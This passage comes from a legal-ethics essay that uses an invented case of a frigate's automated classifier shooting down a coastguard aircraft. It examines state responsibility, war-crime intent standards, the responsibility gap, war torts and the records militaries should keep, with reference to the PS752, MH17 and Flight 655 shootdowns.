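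The frigate's case falls between the two versions because a person could stop the shot, but nobody verified the target. Less checking was feasible than with villagers on foot because a missile leaves less time. However, the software could have tested the track's speed in a fraction of a second if the rule had required it.

It is also unclear whose belief has to be reasonable. The captain believed that the classifier could distinguish missiles from aircraft, and the operator, who had ten seconds, relied on its score. If a court considers only the operator, nearly any mistake will seem reasonable, because nobody can check much in that time. A state could then improve its legal position by giving its operators less time. A court should instead judge the navy as a whole, which had months to decide on a minimum speed and could have found out about coastguard flights before sending the ship.

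### Why the navy's act is the state's act

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules of state responsibility in 2001. A state is responsible when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. A navy is an organ of the state, so its officers' official acts count as the state's own, even if the officers exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Attribution does not depend on anyone's state of mind or require the proof of causation that many national liability laws demand.

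It therefore makes no difference to B whether the captain, the operator or the software triggered the launch. Pacholska explains that the commander's decision to use the weapon is enough to connect its effects to the state. A few scholars argue that a state cannot be held responsible for a fully autonomous machine that it does not directly control. Pacholska replies that courts could treat a machine able to rewrite its own rules as an agent of the state, so the state could be held responsible for it without anyone having to find the commander at fault. The frigate's classifier cannot rewrite its rules, so B would not need this theory.

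A might call the launch a malfunction, but nothing on the frigate broke. The classifier ran as its engineers had built it, and the firing rule ran as its author had written it. Pacholska notes that a simple mechanical malfunction usually counts as *force majeure*, an event beyond a state's control that excuses a breach, whereas a state may have to answer for an overlooked design failure.

### Flight PS752 and its court cases

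On 8 January 2020 Iranian forces shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 soon after it left Tehran, killing 176 people. The launch was a human decision. Iran was expecting an American attack, and an air defence crew mistook the airliner for a threat. Iranian authorities reported that the missile unit was misaligned by 105 degrees.

*The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, a Government of Canada report, places much of the blame on people above the crew that fired. Its investigators concluded that the unit's commanders should have noticed such a large error, and that Iran's own procedures required the crew to get approval before firing. Iran had also rated the risk to civil aviation as low and left its airspace open. The investigators could not establish what information had reached the crew, because Iran left its military findings out of its final report.

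Nobody seriously disputes that the act was Iran's, but more than six years later no international court has ruled on whether it was lawful. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom are pursuing two cases, each under a different aviation treaty.

| | Montreal Convention | Chicago Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Unlawful acts against the safety of civil aviation | The use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight |
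| Start | The four states asked for arbitration in December 2022, then went to the International Court of Justice | The four states applied to the ICAO Council on 8 January 2024 |
| Iran's objection | On 16 January 2025 Iran disputed the court's jurisdiction and the admissibility of the claim | Iran disputed the council's jurisdiction, and the council rejected this on 17 March 2025 |
| Latest step | The four states answered Iran's objections on 16 May 2025 | Iran appealed to the court on 17 April 2025, and the four states replied on 27 March 2026 |

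The International Court of Justice's *Aerial Incident of 8 January 2020* (2025) and its press release on the appeal (International Court of Justice, 2025) give the dates of Iran's objections and appeal. PS752 Justice's *Chronology of Justice*, kept by the victims' families, records no step in either case after the reply of March 2026. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Canada, Sweden, UK jointly file counter-memorial against Iran* (2026) also reports that reply. The ICAO case is on hold until the court decides the appeal. In both cases the parties are still arguing about who may hear the claim.

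Iran conceded that its missile had hit the aircraft. But the four states complained that Iran considered the matter resolved and refused to acknowledge any international legal responsibility, according to Iran's application to the court (International Court of Justice, 2025).

B could find it even harder to find a court with jurisdiction. Both aviation treaties protect civil aircraft and exclude aircraft in military, customs or police service, which probably include coastguard aircraft. B would have to rely on the UN Charter and general international law, and neither gives the court jurisdiction unless A has consented to it in some way.

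### What a crime requires

A state can be responsible even if no one meant harm, but a war crime requires a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. Hathaway and Khan (2024) explain in *"Mistakes" in War* that this standard excuses a person who honestly believed the target was not civilian, even if the mistake was unreasonable.

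Hathaway and Khan argue that recklessness is enough under the wider customary law of war crimes, relying on judgments of the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Sierra Leone. A reckless person knows of a substantial risk and accepts it. Negligence is the failure to notice or guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have foreseen. It is not enough for a war crime under either standard, apart from a special rule for commanders.

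National courts can apply ordinary criminal law, which sometimes covers more conduct. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men, in their absence, of murder over the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which killed 298 people. The court accepted that the missile crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but found that the crew had still intended to destroy an aircraft and kill the people inside.

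Legal scholars disagreed about whether shooting down MH17 was also a war crime. Kevin Jon Heller thought it was murder but not a war crime, if the separatists honestly believed they were firing at a military transport. William Burke-White thought that even an accidental strike would be a war crime if the attackers had skipped basic checks on what the aircraft was.

The Dutch court's reasoning would not apply to the frigate's crew, because they believed that the system was firing at a missile, which has nobody inside, and so did not intend to kill anyone. Members of a state's regular navy can also usually claim immunities that the court denied to the men convicted over MH17.

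### The people behind the launch

The table applies these standards to the five people or bodies closest to the launch. What each of them knew is part of the invented case.

| Who | Duty | What they knew | What would make it a crime | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the firing rule | Write criteria that separate attackers from other traffic | Slow aircraft could meet the rule, but the classifier was supposed to exclude them | Knowing that the classifier often failed to exclude them, and accepting the deaths that would follow | No charge; the navy rewrites the rule |
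| Captain | Use automatic mode only when the threat justifies it, and find out what else is flying nearby | The warning, and that the navy had approved the classifier; nothing about coastguard flights | Accepting a substantial risk to civilians, or gross carelessness under national law | Loss of command |
| Operator | Watch the system and stop wrong shots | The score, the course and the missing IFF reply; the speed was on another display | Recognising the aircraft and letting the system fire, or gross carelessness under national law | A reprimand, or a charge of negligence |
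| Test authority | Test the system in realistic conditions and report its limits | Its tests included few low-flying patrol aircraft | Approving a system that it knew to be unsafe | Criticism in the inquiry's report |
| Contractor | Meet the specification and disclose defects | Its training data included few such aircraft | Deliberately hiding a dangerous defect | A lawsuit that probably fails |

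The captain had a good reason to enable automatic mode, because a missile from a shore 40 km away could arrive in little over two minutes. But the captain did not ask about other aircraft, which weakens the captain's case. One radio call to B's air traffic controllers might have revealed the search flight, although a captain who expects an attack from B may not want to contact it.

The operator could have noticed that the track was too slow for a typical subsonic missile. In ten seconds the aircraft covered 1.2 km, while such a missile would have covered about 3 km. Two distance readings would have shown the difference, but only to an operator trained to compare them.

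The contractor's position depends partly on whether the software keeps learning after delivery. Rethinking SLIC, a research project on liability for international crimes, notes that a weapon that learns in use may behave in ways its manufacturer could not have foreseen. Unforeseeability would be a poor defence here, because the classifier did not change after delivery. The contractor would do better to argue that the navy approved the specification. In an American court, it might also rely on the combat exception that defeated the families in *Koohi*, but that exception might not apply because A and B were at peace.

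### Three changes to the facts

Suppose that, before the voyage, the test authority had found that the classifier mistook one in 20 low-flying patrol aircraft for missiles. If the captain had read this and used automatic mode near a busy coast without adding a speed test, a prosecutor could argue recklessness. If the test authority had not passed the finding on, the captain would bear little of the blame, but the officials who approved the system would still be open to it. Because people who know of a defect bear more of the blame for it, officials also have a reason not to find out. If they had a duty to test the system and pass on the results, they could not use ignorance as an excuse.

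Patriot's record makes this variation realistic, since testers had known before the 2003 war of the fault behind the Tornado shootdown.

Suppose instead that the navy had tested the classifier only on the open ocean, and that its manual restricted automatic mode to waters more than 100 km from land. The captain would then have broken an explicit limit, so negligence would be much easier to prove. *War Torts* (Crootof 2016) treats the reckless deployment in a city of a weapon that cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones as an easy case. A coast with fishing boats and patrol aircraft is less crowded than a city, and the captain had an urgent warning, so whether the captain was reckless would still be open to argument. If officers at headquarters had known of the limit when they ordered the frigate to that position, they would share the blame.

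In the last variation, an unknown party sends false radar signals that make the aircraft appear to be flying at 300 metres per second. A speed test would not have helped, and A's mistake looks far more reasonable. The sender may be guilty of a serious crime for using the frigate to kill nine people. On the objective view, A still had no right to fire, though it could seek compensation from the sender. A would have difficulty proving that the signals were false, because it would have an obvious motive to invent such an attack and B would have no reason to take its word.

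### Sparrow's responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is said to exist when a machine causes a wrong for which no person can fairly be blamed. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument for it in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, the programmers of a truly autonomous weapon cannot fairly be blamed for choices they neither made nor could predict. Commanders cannot control those choices, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to blame them. The machine cannot be held responsible either, because punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow concludes that armed forces should not use such weapons.

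The argument is sound on punishment, since none of the five in the table committed a war crime on the original facts. It is weaker as a claim that nobody is to blame, because the launch followed from ordinary human choices that others can examine and criticise. Somebody left out a minimum speed, somebody approved a classifier trained on few patrol aircraft, and somebody sent the ship close to a coast without information about local flights.

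Sparrow was also writing about machines with more independence than the frigate's system. That system chose its target only from a class that people had set, and its behaviour did not change during the voyage.

The responsibility gap also does not depend on autonomy, so banning autonomous weapons would not close it. A human decided to fire at Flight 655, and in the end nobody was even reprimanded. Pacholska makes the same point about the law, arguing that if honest mistakes do not violate it, the gap exists whether the false information came from software or from a human sentry.

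### Command responsibility and negligence

A common reply to Sparrow is that commanders can be responsible for their weapons as they are for their troops. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is guilty if they have effective control over subordinates, know or have reason to know of their subordinates' crimes, and fail to prevent or punish those crimes.

Crootof shows that this doctrine fits a machine badly. It requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, which a machine without a mind cannot do. The captain also cannot punish a machine and may be unable to stop it in time. The "reason to know" standard is hard to apply too, because a court would have to decide whether an earlier mistake by one classifier puts captains on notice about every ship that carries the same software. The Rome Statute's rule for commanders is looser, since it covers what they "should have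 known", but it still concerns crimes committed by people under their command.

Legislators could instead make it a crime to deploy such a weapon negligently, and there are precedents for punishing negligence in war. In 1921 a German court convicted an officer of causing death through culpable negligence, after he passed on what he wrongly believed was an order to kill wounded enemies. Crootof reports that Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for war crimes committed through negligence. The lawyer Geoffrey Corn would extend responsibility to the officials who buy and approve a weapon, if its failure was objectively foreseeable. In the frigate example, those officials would include the test authority.

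Crootof opposes making negligence a basis for war crimes, because criminal law is meant to stop an activity, while the law of war accepts that some civilians will die in lawful attacks. If every civilian death caused by carelessness were a war crime, almost every commander would be a war criminal, and governments would prosecute only their enemies.

This objection is convincing for international courts but less so for national ones. Taiwan convicted three sailors of causing death by negligence over the missile that killed a fishing captain, without turning every officer into a criminal. But that accident happened in harbour during a drill, and courts may be more reluctant to judge a crew who thought they were about to be attacked. A would also have to be willing to try its own sailors for killing citizens of a hostile country.

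### Elish's warning about the nearest human

Even where negligence law holds someone liable, it may be the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. In her comparison, the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the system and those who built it, as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside.

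Crootof recounts one of Elish's examples, the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. The aircraft stalled, and its pilots could have recovered. But the stall alarm went silent when the stall became so severe that the readings passed the alarm's limits. Each time the pilot took the right action, the stall eased, the readings came back within the limits and the alarm sounded again, which made the action seem wrong. The pilots made a mistake, but the alarm had made it more likely.

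The frigate's operator is in a similar position. The navy can say that a trained human was supervising and failed to press the button, which is true but makes the system look sounder than it was. The captain is also open to blame, as the captain of Gettysburg was despite the ship's faulty equipment.

Elish's warning describes a tendency with exceptions. The Danish inquiries blamed only the officer at the panel, but Taiwan's investigators eventually extended the blame to an admiral. Blaming the system can also be too easy, since a captain who skips an available check has made their own choice.

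A navy could test whether blaming the operator is fair by showing a recording of the operator's screen to 20 other trained operators, without telling them how it ended. If 18 of them also let the system fire, the fault lies mainly in the design or the training, and punishing one sailor will not prevent the next mistaken launch. The original operator bears more of the blame if 18 of them stop it. The navy should mix in recordings of real attacks, or the operators will guess what the test is about and stop every launch.

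### War torts: making the state pay

Crootof accepts Sparrow's point that punishing individuals would often be unjust, but not his conclusion that armed forces must give up the weapons. A tort is a civil wrong, such as a careless injury, for which the victim can claim money even if no one committed a crime. Crootof proposes "war torts", serious violations of the law of armed conflict for which a state would have to pay. The state would be strictly liable for violations involving autonomous weapons, meaning victims would not have to prove that anyone had been careless.

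Crootof gives several reasons for strict liability. Victims could almost never prove which programmer, tester or officer had failed. The state chose to use a dangerous weapon and is the only party able to make it safer. Under a negligence rule, a state that took the required care would owe nothing, however often it used the weapon. Strict liability would also give it a reason to use the weapon less. The state could reduce its liability only by proving that the victims had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk, and A could hardly prove that of a crew looking for a fishing boat.

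Crootof also thinks governments would find it easier to pay if doing so did not brand them as criminals. The 1996 settlement over Flight 655 supports this, since the United States paid without admitting fault. But Crootof cites the shootdown as an error by an autonomous weapon system, writing that Aegis mislabelled the airliner as an F-14. The US inquiry found that sailors applied that label. If liability depended on whether a machine or a person had made the error, governments would fight over this kind of detail.

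The 2016 proposal has a larger gap because the state must pay, without proof of carelessness, only after a serious violation of the law of armed conflict. If Pacholska is right that an honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation, A could owe the nine families nothing. Crootof's 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, closes most of this gap by making the state also pay for lawful acts in armed conflict that harm civilians. It would still be uncertain whether a single mistaken shot in peacetime counts as an armed conflict.

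Money is also a weak deterrent for a state. Suppose A's ships spend 500 nights a year in automatic mode, with a 1 in 50,000 chance each night of a mistaken launch that kills nine people. A should then expect 0.09 deaths a year. At about $250,000 per death, roughly what the heirs of the Iranian victims of Flight 655 received on average, the expected cost is $22,500 a year. At $5 million per death, it is $450,000. A finance ministry considering only these sums would not fund a $2 million-a-year testing programme to avoid costs this small. Apart from the Flight 655 figure, these numbers are invented, but expected deaths or payments would have to be far higher to change the result.

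War torts would therefore help the families more than they would improve safety. That is still a considerable gain, because the families could be paid while governments argued about blame, as the Taiwanese fishing captain's family was. A separate duty to publish what went wrong would probably do more than the payment to prevent another mistaken launch.

### The records a ship must keep

All these approaches depend on evidence that only the navy has. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) proposes that military AI systems continuously archive their actions, the sequence of their decisions and their operators' inputs. The archive is meant to support a chain of responsibility from the system's configuration before a mission to the review afterwards.

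For the frigate, such an archive would need at least the following.

| Record | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Mode changes, with times and names | Whether a machine or a person made the decision to fire |
| The firing rule and its author's reasons | Whether someone weighed the risk of leaving out a minimum speed |
| Raw radar and IFF data, stored before the classifier processes them | Whether the classifier was wrong or someone had deceived the sensors |
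| An exact copy of the classifier, with its settings | Why the aircraft scored 94% |
| What each screen showed, and every button pressed | What the operator could have noticed in ten seconds |
| Voice circuits and incoming intelligence | Whether the captain had good reason to expect an attack |
| Test reports and fault notices, with proof of who received them | Who knew about a defect, and when |

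The screen recordings are easy to overlook. The Vincennes investigators had none for the captain's own display.

Investigators could rerun the engagement with an exact copy of the classifier and the same radar data, changing one input at a time. If the score fell from 94% to 20% when they raised the aircraft's height by 100 metres, they would know that the model had relied mostly on height. If the navy updated the software the following week without keeping a copy, it would destroy this evidence, perhaps unintentionally.

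The archive also needs a keeper with no stake in the result. PS752 Justice reports that, after six years of campaigning by the families, ICAO's council has changed its rules to deal with conflicts of interest in accident investigations. The change takes effect in November 2028. But the rules cover civil aircraft, so a navy that shot down a coastguard aircraft could still investigate itself. Before anyone knows whom the archive will embarrass, a copy should therefore go automatically to an inspector outside the fleet's chain of command.
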